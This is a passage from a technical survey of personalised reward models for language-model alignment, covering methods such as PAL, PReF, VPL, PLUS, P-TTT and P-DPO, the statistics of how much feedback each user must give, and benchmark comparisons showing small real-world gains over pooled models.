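A weighted sum assumes that more of a quality is always better, or always worse, unless a basis function happens to bend. Many tastes have a middle. Someone who likes answers of about 200 words will prefer 150 words to 50 and also to 600. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, represent such tastes by giving each user an ideal point, and they score an answer by its distance from that point:

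dᵤ(x, y) = ‖f(x, y) − f(aᵤ)‖²

The function f maps text to a point in a space that all users share, and aᵤ is the user's ideal before f maps it. The probability that the user prefers answer A to answer B is the sigmoid of B's distance from the mapped ideal minus A's distance from it, so the user is more likely to prefer the closer answer.

To avoid fitting every coordinate of each user's ideal point, PAL learns K prototypes and makes each ideal point a blend of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In PAL, this restriction still allows opposite tastes. If the two prototypes are at 100 and 400 words, users near the two ends will rank a short and a long answer in opposite orders. But a user who wants 1,000 words is outside that range, and the closest ideal PAL can assign them is 400 words.

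A new user who has made no comparisons can start from the average of the existing users' ideals. Once they have made a few comparisons, the developer fits their K weights and leaves the map and prototypes unchanged. In a variant of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt, so a prototype could favour short answers to coding questions and long answers to history questions. Bose and colleagues show that this variant is a special case of the weighted sum.

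### Learning a basis that suits new users

All of these methods depend on a basis of features that captures differences between people. Barreto and colleagues warn against making it too large or too small. With too many features, each training user can end up with their own, and the model becomes a collection of separate reward models that are of little use for new users.

Joint training has many poor solutions, so PReF computes its starting values from the users' choices. The developer arranges these choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these become the starting values for the basis and the weights. Training then improves them with the usual loss and a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead,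 the results varied much more between runs.

The technique needs many people to judge the same pairs. If only one person judges a pair, that judgement can't show whether their taste differs from everybody else's. Participants in the PRISM dataset rarely saw the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate users and supply about 50 judgements per prompt. The resulting basis reflects differences between simulated users, which may not match the differences between real people.

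Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, choose the starting weights for a different purpose, which is to make it easy to adapt to the next user. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, repeats three steps during training:

1. Take a small batch of users and divide each person's pairs into a small set for fitting and a larger set for checking. In the experiments, the split was 10% to 90%.
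2. In the inner loop, start every user from the same weights w₀ and take one gradient step on the fitting set, as in the worked example.
3. In the outer loop, measure how well the adapted weights predict the checking set, then change w₀ and the basis functions so that the adapted weights would have done better.

For a new user, the weights start at the final w₀ and are updated with the same kind of step. Training selects w₀ for how well the weights perform after that step, so w₀ itself need not suit the average user. Ordinary training does not test whether a few answers are enough to move the weights in the right direction.

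Meta Reward Modeling also pays more attention to users who remain hard to predict. In the outer loop, it multiplies a user's loss L by

sigmoid((L − τ)/γ)

where τ is a threshold, set in the main experiments so that about half of the users in a batch lie above it, and γ controls how sharply the multiplier rises. With γ = 0.5, as in those experiments, a user whose loss is 1 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.88, and one whose loss is 1 below gets 0.12. This should help people with unusual tastes, whom average-based training tends to neglect.

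But a user who clicks at random also has a high loss, and the formula treats them like any other user with a high loss. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that only the hardest tenth of users exceeded it, overall accuracy fell and the hardest users did worse than with a looser threshold.

### What the weights require and where they fail

For each user, a system of this kind stores only the personal weights, which range from two numbers in Meta Reward Modeling to a few dozen in some of Barreto and colleagues' models. To produce answers, a developer can train one policy for each basis function and blend the policies according to the user's weights, instead of training a policy for each person.

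A new user has to supply comparisons, because past conversations without recorded choices don't enter the loss. Some failures come from the user's data, since a mistaken choice can reverse the sign of a weight. Others come from the basis functions. If none of them detects something the user cares about, more comparisons won't fix the problem.

Joint training can also memorise the raters' choices instead of learning general tastes. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe, trained on real people's choices from Community Alignment, fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but predicted only about 61% of held-out ones.

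Basis functions can also learn accidental features of the data. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. Every basis function learned to detect the brackets, which identify the rejected answer perfectly for every user. This inflated the published accuracies. The error was in the data preparation, not the method, but it shows that high held-out accuracy does not prove that a model has learned anything about its users.

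### Giving a shared model the user's history

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids fitting anything to a new user. A network called an encoder reads the user's past comparisons and computes a vector z, and a reward model takes this vector as an additional input:

rᵤ(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z), with z = Q(past comparisons of user u)

Here e is a numerical representation of the answer, Q is the encoder and R is the reward model. The developer trains Q and R together on many users, adding noise to z during training. According to Bose and colleagues, this noise encourages R to produce sensible rewards across the range of possible vectors, not just for those of the training users. For a new user, Q computes a vector from their past choices in one pass.

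R need not be a weighted sum, so it can represent tastes that depend on a combination of features. But nothing tests z against the user's own answers. A logistic regression adjusts the weights until they fit the new user's choices as well as the basis and the shrinkage allow. An encoder estimates z based on the users in its training data, and if the estimate is wrong for someone unusual, no later step corrects it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that VPL stopped improving after about ten answers from a simulated user, while PReF continued to improve.

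CoPL, a 2025 method by Choi and colleagues, relies more directly on similar people. It builds a graph linking users to the answers they judged and uses it to give people with similar choices similar vectors. It derives a new user's vector from those of existing users who made similar choices. This helps when each person has given little feedback. But the new user must have judged some of the same answers as other people, and if nobody shares their tastes, CoPL has no closely matching users to draw on.

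A vector is hard for anyone to read. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, replace it with a written summary. Their method, PLUS, trains two language models in alternation. One of them, the summariser, reads a user's past conversations and writes a short description of the person. The reward model reads this description together with two answers to a new prompt and predicts which one the user chose. The summariser then receives a reward equal to

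ln sigmoid(r(preferred, summary) − r(rejected, summary))

The reward model's training score is higher the more confidently it predicted the right choice. Reinforcement learning makes summaries with high rewards more likely, the developer updates the reward model on the new summaries, and the cycle repeats.

The training is necessary because the reward model needs a description of the sort of answers a user likes, and an ordinary summary tends to record what they talked about instead. Nam and colleagues report that even GPT-4's summaries often left out the important details. PLUS can use past conversations that contain no recorded choices, whereas VPL needs both the preferred and the rejected answers. Users can also read and edit their summary, which would be hard to do with a weight of −0.35 on an unnamed function.

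However, the reward depends only on whether a summary helps predict choices. A guess about the user's politics would earn a higher reward if it improved the prediction, whether or not it was true. SynthesizeMe, which Ryan and colleagues introduced in 2025, also represents the user in words. It has a language model reason about a person's earlier choices and write a persona, then adds the persona to the prompt of a language model that judges new answers.

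The simplest option is to put the person's past comparisons into the prompt, with each answer labelled as chosen or rejected. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained to read such prompts use the labels. When they swapped the labels, so that the history described someone with the opposite tastes, an average of 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap did not change.

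The models did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a model's accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on held-out pairs was 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked, instead of learning which answers the user liked. The users were simulated. The models also had at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones might use the labels better. But Barreto and colleagues had found that two much larger models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed at chance when given ten of a simulated user's choices in the prompt, although the tastes in that test were odd, such as a liking for adverbs.

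All of these methods store a history, a vector or a text for each user, and a new user can start without any fitting. Their success depends on whether the shared model learned from the people it was trained on how to interpret such inputs. A system can therefore hold a complete and accurate record of someone's choices and still score answers as it would for anybody else.

### Writing the history into the model

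Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, is a form of test-time training, which changes some of a model's parameters while the model is in use. It reads each past comparison once and updates a selected matrix W inside the network:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size. Because the update is a fixed formula, the system doesn't need to run gradient descent through the whole network for each user.

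In the simplified case of a single layer, the effect on a new answer with representation k is an extra reward proportional to

Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, with the sum running over the user's past comparisons

An answer therefore gets a positive bonus if it resembles the answers the user chose more than those they rejected. If the representation measured only brevity and caution, the three comparisons in the worked example would add up to (−1, 2), and the bonus would be proportional to twice the caution minus the brevity. Swapping all the labels would reverse the sign of the bonus. In the tests with several layers, swapping the labels changed 78% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 14% when the history was in the prompt.

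The formula gives every comparison equal influence, even if the model already predicted the choice, whereas in the Bradley–Terry fit a comparison loses influence once the model predicts it well. The formula also counts an answer from a year ago as much as one from today, and Wang and colleagues leave changing tastes to future work. P-TTT needs labelled comparisons, as the shared-basis methods do, and its published tests used only simulated users.

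### Tuning the policy directly

P-DPO, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds on direct preference optimisation and so has no separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities take the place of a reward, and P-DPO makes them personal by giving the policy a learned vector for each user u:

rᵤ(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x, u)/π₀(y | x))

Here π is the policy being tuned, π₀ is the policy before tuning, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. An answer has a high reward for a user if tuning has made the policy more likely to give it to that user. The developer puts this reward into the usual loss and adjusts the policy and the users' vectors together.

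P-DPO stores one vector per user alongside a shared policy. A user who was absent from training has no vector, so the policy can't treat them differently from anyone else unless the developer fits one to their choices. Chen and colleagues, who developed PAL, compared it with P-DPO on pairs of summaries where users chose only by length. Most users preferred long summaries and the rest preferred short ones. P-DPO predicted 91% of choices for users it had trained on but 55% for unseen users, the same as direct preference optimisation with no user vectors. PAL reached 92% for unseen users after fitting its weights to ten comparisons from each. The test was easy for PAL because its two prototypes could match the two types of user exactly.

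In P-DPO, each user's vector also works only with the policy it was trained with, so a developer who replaces the policy has to train the vectors again from the recorded choices. A personal reward model scores text from any source, so the developer can keep the users' weights when the policy changes.

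## How much feedback does one person have to give?

A few answers from one person are enough to improve on the population average if people differ a lot and each person answers consistently, but the same improvement can take dozens if people are much alike or often contradict themselves. The number of answers needed is easiest to calculate when users can report the preference as a number, such as their preferred response length.

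### When a personal estimate beats the average

Suppose that users' true preferred lengths vary around the population average with variance τ². Each time the system asks, the user reports their preferred length with a random error of variance σ². The developer can estimate a new user's preferred length in three ways:

- **Pooled guess.** Use the population average for everyone. The expected squared error is τ², however many reports the user gives.
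- **Own mean.** Average the user's n reports and ignore everybody else's. The error is σ²/n.
- **Shrinkage.** Give the user's own mean a weight of w and the population average a weight of 1 − w. The error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

In the shrinkage formula, the first term comes from noise in the reports and the second from pulling the user towards the average. The sum is smallest when

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), which gives an error of 1/(1/τ² + n/σ²)

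This is lower than either of the other errors for any number of reports. With τ = 50 words and σ = 100 words, the typical errors (the square roots of the expected squared errors) are as follows:

| Reports from the user | Pooled guess | Own mean | Shrinkage | Weight on own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 words | 100 words | 45 words | 20% |
| 4 | 50 words | 50 words | 35 words | 50% |
| 16 | 50 words | 25 words | 22 words | 80% |

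If the population average is 200 words and a new user's first report is 300, the shrinkage estimate is 220. A system that used only the mean of the user's own reports would need n = σ²/τ² = 4 of them to be as accurate as the population average.

The gain depends on how much people differ relative to how inconsistent each person is. If τ were 20 words instead of 50, the user's own mean would need 25 reports to be as accurate as the pooled guess. Even with shrinkage, 16 reports would only reduce the typical error from 20 words to 16. The same arithmetic applies to the number of votes needed to learn someone's preferred room temperature and to the weights in a shared basis, where the penalty λ sets the amount of shrinkage. If users' weights follow a normal distribution with variance τ², the matching penalty is λ = 1/τ².

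The table assumes that the developer knows the population average exactly. If the developer had estimated it from one report by each of ten people, the average would typically be off by 35 words. The pooled guess would then miss a new user's preference by 61 words instead of 50, and the shrinkage estimate after one report would miss by 53 instead of 45. With 1,000 people, the average would be off by less than four words. But a larger sample doesn't help users whom the raters don't represent. If the average is 60 words too long for a group of users, half of that bias remains in the shrinkage estimate for one of them after four reports from that user.

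Shrinkage also minimises the error across all users, which can increase the error for some of them. If a user wants 400 words when the average is 200, the shrinkage estimate is typically off by 103 words after four reports, while the mean of their own reports is off by 50. Users with very unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from a personal model, therefore have to give more feedback before it fits them.

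### Why a choice tells less than a number

Most personal reward models learn from choices between two answers, and a choice contains less information than a numerical report. If a user sees one answer of 150 words and another of 250, and picks the one closer to the length they want at that moment, the choice shows whether that length is above or below 200 words, but not by how much.

Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, so it can quantify the loss. If the length the user has in mind varies normally around their true preference with the same σ of 100 words, a choice between two answers carries at most 2/π, or 64%, of the information in a numerical report. It reaches this maximum when the midpoint between the two answers' lengths equals the user's true preference. The figure drops to 44% if the midpoint is 100 words away. At 200 words it is 13%,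 because the user nearly always makes the same choice and each additional one adds little information. Matching 16 reports would take about 25 comparisons with the midpoint at the true preference, or about 120 with the midpoint 200 words away.

This assumes that people's answers are equally noisy in both tasks. But people may find it harder to put a number on a preference than to choose, especially for qualities such as warmth that have no natural unit.

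### More functions, more answers

A reward model usually has to learn several weights for each user, and each weight needs data. If 16 answers are split evenly across eight qualities, each quality gets only two. With the numbers from the length example, the user's own mean would then be a worse estimate than the pooled guess for all eight.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, count the unknowns in an ideal-point model. If options have d features, each user's ideal point consists of d numbers. The measure of distance, which all users share, consists of another d(d + 1)/2. In the most favourable case, each answer reveals exactly how much closer one option is than the other. With eight features, learning from a single user would take 8 + 36 = 44 such answers. With 100 users, the 36 shared numbers add less than half an answer per person on average, but everyone still has to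 give at least eight answers about their own ideal point. Canal and colleagues also prove that when choices are noisy and there are many users, the number of comparisons needed per user grows in proportion to d instead of d².

PAL reduces the personal part further, to the weights on K shared prototypes. For a simplified version with a linear map, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the model's error for an unseen user can exceed the best achievable error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

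√((d² + dK²)/N) + √(K/m), where N is the number of training users and m is the number of answers from the new user

If the number of prototypes doubles, the new user must give twice as many answers to keep the second term the same. The first term depends on how well the developer has learned the shared part, so the new user's answers can't reduce it. In the easy test where users chose summaries only by length, about 20 answers per unseen user were enough for PAL to match its accuracy for users it had trained on.

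### How PReF improves with each answer

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how PReF, their shared-basis method, improves as a new user answers more questions. GPT-4o supplied the preferences in both of their datasets. In the first, it simulated 84 users with two traits each, such as a preference for concise and humorous answers. In the second, it predicted which answers 1,500 real people would prefer, based on profiles they had filled in for PRISM.

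The researchers measured prediction by ROC AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% when the model separates the two kinds of outcome perfectly. They also measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a language-model judge chose the personalised answer over an ordinary one. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF's AUC was 10–15% higher than a pooled reward model's. Its win rate was about 10% higher on the PRISM profiles and more than 25% higher on the users with two traits.

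On the PRISM profiles, PReF's win rate was 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Putting the instructions that each participant had written for an AI into the prompt gave a win rate of 61.9%. In a separate comparison on the users with two traits, PReF scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the improvement came early. (The paper's text describes these scores as AUC, but the table's caption calls them win rates.)

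Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each user. These models did poorly with few answers, and each needed more than 500 comparisons from its user to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed. With 40 answers per user, PReF's accuracy on the PRISM profiles improved as its basis grew to about six functions, and further functions added little.

These users were easier to learn than most people are likely to be. Someone defined by two fixed traits differs strongly from other users and rarely contradicts themselves, so τ is large and σ is small in the earlier formula. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) found that simulated judges largely repeated their clear preferences when they judged the same pairs again about thirteen hours later. The wording of the description sometimes mattered more. Paraphrasing one persona raised the share of judgements that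 changed with the order of the two answers from 49% to 73%.

Extra answers can also make little difference with simulated users. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took real people's ratings of responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and created simulated users by weighting the five ratings differently for each one. When an unseen user gave 50 answers instead of 10, the accuracy of the paper's method rose only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, stayed at 64.7%. Perhaps ten answers were enough to fit the few personal weights, and most of the remaining errors came from the shared part of the model.

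PerSPL tries to compensate for scarce feedback by using answers that nobody has judged. It fits a personal model to the user's choices, uses that model to guess which other answers the user would like or dislike, and then retrains it on the most confident guesses. This raised accuracy for unseen users by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points across four settings. The guesses are based on the same few choices, so they can't reveal tastes that those choices left undetermined.

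Results with real people are less encouraging. Given 12 Chatbot Arena comparisons from each of 19 unseen users, PerSPL predicted 81.0% of choices, while a pooled model predicted 78.1%. Two other personal methods, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, reached 78.4% and 77.2%, so most of PerSPL's advantage may come from its additional training on unjudged answers. Eldagla and colleagues also found that adapting their reward basis decomposition to real people from a few answers did not improve its predictions.

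### Asking more informative questions

A developer can reduce the number of answers by choosing questions carefully. PReF considers all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the user's answers so far and looks for a pair of answers whose reward gap varies most among them. For a pair with feature gaps Δ, this uncertainty is proportional to

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ)

where H is the information matrix from the earlier example with two features. There, the uncertainty is 0.78 for a question about brevity and 0.85 for one about caution, so PReF would start with caution.

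Each answer about caution would add about 0.19 to that feature's entry in H. If the fitted weight stayed about the same, two such answers would raise the entry from 1.39 to 1.78, above the 1.64 for brevity. PReF would then switch to asking about brevity.

In simulations on the PRISM profiles, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. The rule accounts for how uncertain the reward gap is but not for how predictable the user's choice is, so it could select a question about a quality the user obviously likes, and the answer would add little.

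Shenfeld and colleagues also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each answered 15 questions chosen by the algorithm, then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones on 15 random prompts. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some volunteers preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

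This is evidence that 15 answers from a real person can be useful, even with basis functions trained on simulated users. But PReF selected each personalised response from a large pool of revisions of the ordinary one. The test had no comparison group in which a pooled reward model made the selection, so some revisions may have won because most people would like them. It also had no group that answered random questions, so it remains untested on people whether choosing questions carefully reduces the number needed.

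### How consistently people repeat their judgements

Few studies ask the same person to judge the same AI answers twice. If errors are independent, the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply that people picked the answer they really preferred about 85% of the time when the preference was strong and 71% when it was slight. The majority of three judgements would then identify a strong preference 94% of the time, but a slight preference would require 13 judgements for the same reliability.

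The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 pairs from a study of 87 people, or about three per person. That may be enough to model what people in general want, but not to estimate each person's taste separately.

People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of answers were, then rated the same pairs again after a delay. Their two overall scores matched in 16 of 24 cases and never differed by more than one point on a scale that went up to 5. If this holds more widely, the part of a model such as PAL that is shared across users and represents how similar answers are may be easier to learn than each person's preferences.

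In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, whose participants rated answers from 0 to 100. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

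The shrinkage formula treats such differences between a person's ratings as random errors around a true preference, which average out as ratings accumulate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no preference to find, because a person with no view about a greeting still has to enter a number. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, based on what they happen to consider. One person gave a rating of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. More ratings would give a better estimate of this person's average, but that average might predict their next judgement poorly.

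Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 exactly repeated exchanges whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as having no underlying preference and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these counts don't show how common either problem is.

Consistent feedback doesn't guarantee that a personal model has learned the rater's taste. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another takes it to mean "supportive", each may answer consistently and still disagree with the other. A personal model could fit each rater's answers well, but it would have learned how the rater interpreted the instructions rather than what the rater prefers.

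### When preferences change

Old reports become less useful if the user's preference has changed since. Suppose a user gave 16 reports about length a year ago, and people's preferences typically shift by 40 words in a year. The typical error of the user's own mean is now √(25² + 40²) = 47 words, barely better than the pooled guess's typical error of 50. More reports from last year could not bring the typical error below 40 words, because they would all describe the old preference.

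It is uncertain how fast people's preferences about AI answers change. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 PRISM participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed these still represented their preferences. This suggests that general tastes are fairly stable. However, people may readily endorse their own words, and their choices between particular answers can change while a broad description stays the same.

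In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tracked actual choices, though about medical priorities and not AI answers. Over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their own usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when each patient had an advantage over the other.

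The researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. For participants with unstable choices and models, prediction errors were 5–16% higher than for stable participants, and the errors increased over time.

A developer could give recent answers more weight, but this helps only if the person's preferences have really changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the study went on, while others varied without a clear pattern. Someone who considers fewer factors may have thought the matter through or may be tired of the questions. A developer can't tell which from the choices alone, so a system that favours recent answers could replace a considered preference with a careless one.

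## Do personal reward models predict people's choices better than a pooled one?

Personal reward models predict simulated users' choices much better than a pooled model does, by more than 25 percentage points in some tests. On real people's recorded choices, the gain over a good pooled model is usually about one point or nothing. These figures measure accuracy on held-out choices, not how much users like the answers that a personal model helps produce.

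### Simulated users who disagree by design

Researchers who simulate users also decide how much those users disagree. Wang and colleagues tested P-TTT, their method of writing a user's past comparisons into the model, on three datasets of simulated users. Two of them reuse UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated for several qualities. In UF-P-2, one type of user always prefers the answer rated higher for helpfulness, and the other always prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type that chooses by truthfulness and another that chooses by how well the answer follows instructions. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models and prefers the answer that the mixture scores higher. All of these users follow fixed rules, so they never contradict themselves.

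Before predicting a choice, each personal model received four of the user's earlier comparisons. These are the accuracies with the smaller of two base models, which has half a billion parameters:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| User's history in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
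| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

The pooled model's score of 50% on UF-P-2 suggests that the two types of user disagree about nearly every pair, so any answer the model favours is wrong for one of them. One clear comparison is enough to tell the types apart, and both appear in the training data. With four types, some users share a preference, so the pooled model does better and P-TTT's lead falls from 26 points to 6. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on which users the researchers chose to simulate. Even when users disagree, a personal model may not beat the pooled one, as VPL did about as well as the pooled model on all three datasets.

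Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. In P-SOUPS, a language model wrote answers for six simulated users with opposite preferences for expertise, style and amount of information. The users disagreed on nearly every pair of answers, and at least 30% of them departed from the majority on 98% of pairs. In the study's version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models served as the users. At least one disagreed with the rest on 87% of pairs, but at least 30% departed from the majority on only 16%. The third dataset, Reddit TL;DR, records real raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Among its five busiest raters, at least one disagreed with the rest on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% departed from the majority on 27%.

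When users strongly disagreed, the methods' accuracies differed by up to 36%. The most accurate method on all three datasets learns a vector for each user alongside a shared reward model, much as P-DPO does for a policy. It was up to 6% more accurate than a separate reward model for each user. On the Reddit summaries, however, nearly all the methods, including the pooled model, performed about equally well. The exception was a method that put three of the user's most relevant past comparisons into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter language model, which did little better than chance on all three datasets.

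A method can have high average accuracy and still predict poorly for the users who most need a personal model. In PersonalLLM, the pooled model badly predicted the choices of the simulated user who agreed least with the majority. A separate model for that user captured those choices, while the method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalising a reward model weakens its general judgement. They took a reward model already trained to recognise safe answers and sound reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices, and retested it on RewardBench, a standard set of pairs in which one answer is better by general criteria. On the two simulated datasets, it became better at predicting the user, but its scores on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On the Reddit summaries, both stayed about the same. The baseline was the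 reward model before any fine-tuning, so part of the drop may come from further training on these datasets rather than from fitting the model to one person. The test also measured only the reward model's judgement, not the behaviour of a policy tuned with it.

### Real people's requirements, generated answers

Some tests use information from real people but not their choices between answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each asked by a different user, from a dataset that also lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and one that deliberately avoided them. The first counts as the preferred answer, although the user never saw either.

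The most accurate reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, without any information about the user. The researchers explain that personal requirements partly overlap with what most people want. Human raters also scored the preferred answers 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for general helpfulness on a five-point scale, so the pairs differ in more than taste.

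Among models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, a pooled reward model scored 58% to 61%. VPL scored about 67% on two of the three topics and 58% on the other, as did GPO (group preference optimisation), a small network that predicts a person's next choice from representations of their earlier ones. But in the main comparison the researchers withheld the users' histories from all the models, so it's hard to attribute VPL and GPO's higher scores to knowledge of the user.

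When the researchers added the raw histories, which consist of earlier questions and explanations, general reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate model to turn each history into a list of likely requirements. With that list, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no history. A reward model that is given the true requirements picks the right answer almost every time. This suggests that reward models can use information about a person when it is given as explicit requirements, and that the hard part is inferring those requirements from past behaviour.

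Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that are more accurate on their benchmark lead to better answers. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the resulting answers, as judged by a language model that was given the requirements. The rank correlation was 0.26 when each reward model selected the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to tune the policy. Both are higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this size could easily arise by chance.

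A person's own writing is another source of evidence. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, trained a small model to pick, from many candidate texts, the one worded most like what the user had actually written. Its input is the text generator's internal representation of the user's history. On all nine datasets, it chose better than four general reward models hundreds of times its size. But those four hadn't been trained on the task, and the best of them overtook the small model after such training. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the user from the benefit of training on the task. People may also like answers that are nothing like their own writing.

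### Recorded choices in PRISM and Reddit TL;DR

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They talked with language models, often about subjects where values matter, and rated the answers. PRISM covers many people but has little data on each. When Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on it, they kept 1,287 people with about six conversations each. Their version of Reddit TL;DR has only 40 raters, but each judged about 3,750 pairs.

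In each test, half of the people were unseen users, whose choices served only for adapting the model and checking it. On Reddit, the researchers limited the training data to 100 or 150 pairs per person, and unseen users gave 50 pairs each. They repeated everything with 20 random splits and averaged accuracy over people:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs | Reddit, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
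| General reward model, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |

On PRISM, none of the earlier personal methods beat the pooled model. On Reddit, LoRe and GPO beat it by half a point or less, no more than their scores typically varied between random splits. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to Reddit having more feedback per person. Their own method beat the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM and by 1.0 to 1.2 on Reddit. The table appears to report the version of their method that shares its starting point with the pooled model. Another version, built on a newer general reward model, reached 65.3% on PRISM. PerSPL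 led by three points on Chatbot Arena, but that result came from only 19 people.

Most of the improvement came from pooling. Training on all the PRISM participants' choices together raised the general reward model's accuracy by 4.9 points, and Meta Reward Modeling added another 0.5. On Reddit, with 100 pairs per person, the gains were 5.2 and 1.0 points.

Even the last half point of improvement may not come entirely from personalization. Meta Reward Modeling is trained differently from the pooled model, which could improve predictions for everyone. When Cai and colleagues fitted each person's weights without the specially trained starting point, accuracy on PRISM dropped to 63.1%, below the pooled model's. But their method's lead grew as unseen users supplied more examples, which suggests that the personal weights also helped.

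On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy averaged 38%, below chance, for the tenth of users it predicted worst. Much of this may reflect bad luck rather than very unusual tastes. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. When users have few test pairs, it is hard to tell those the model misrepresents from those whose test choices it got wrong by chance.

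### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues measured more directly how much the personal weights contributed by setting all the personal deviations in their reward basis decomposition to zero. They used the English-language choices of 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per person, and the choices of 1,029 people from PRISM.

On Community Alignment, a general reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the fitted model predicted 67%. Setting each person's deviations from the population reward to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about seven choices in 10,000. The three-point improvement therefore came from the part of the model shared by everyone. In both datasets, the reward fitted to a person predicted that person's choices no better than the reward fitted to somebody else.

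Too much shrinkage could have produced this result by suppressing real differences. To check, the researchers tried nine penalties on the deviations, including zero, and found no gain with any of them. They also found no gain when they looked only at the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or only at the 37 with at least 250.

The choice of pool mattered much more than personal weights. On one split of the data, the population part fitted to Community Alignment predicted 70.5% of that dataset's held-out choices, while the part fitted to PRISM predicted only 60% of them, fewer than the general reward model did. The two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their participants, so this doesn't show that the people had different tastes. But a developer whose pooled model performs badly might gain more from a better-matched pool than from personal weights.

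The researchers removed the deviations only after training, so a record of who made each choice might still have helped the model learn a better population part. The population part scored 70.5% on Community Alignment, while an ordinary logistic regression that ignored identity scored 65% on the same split. Differences in shrinkage could also explain this gap.

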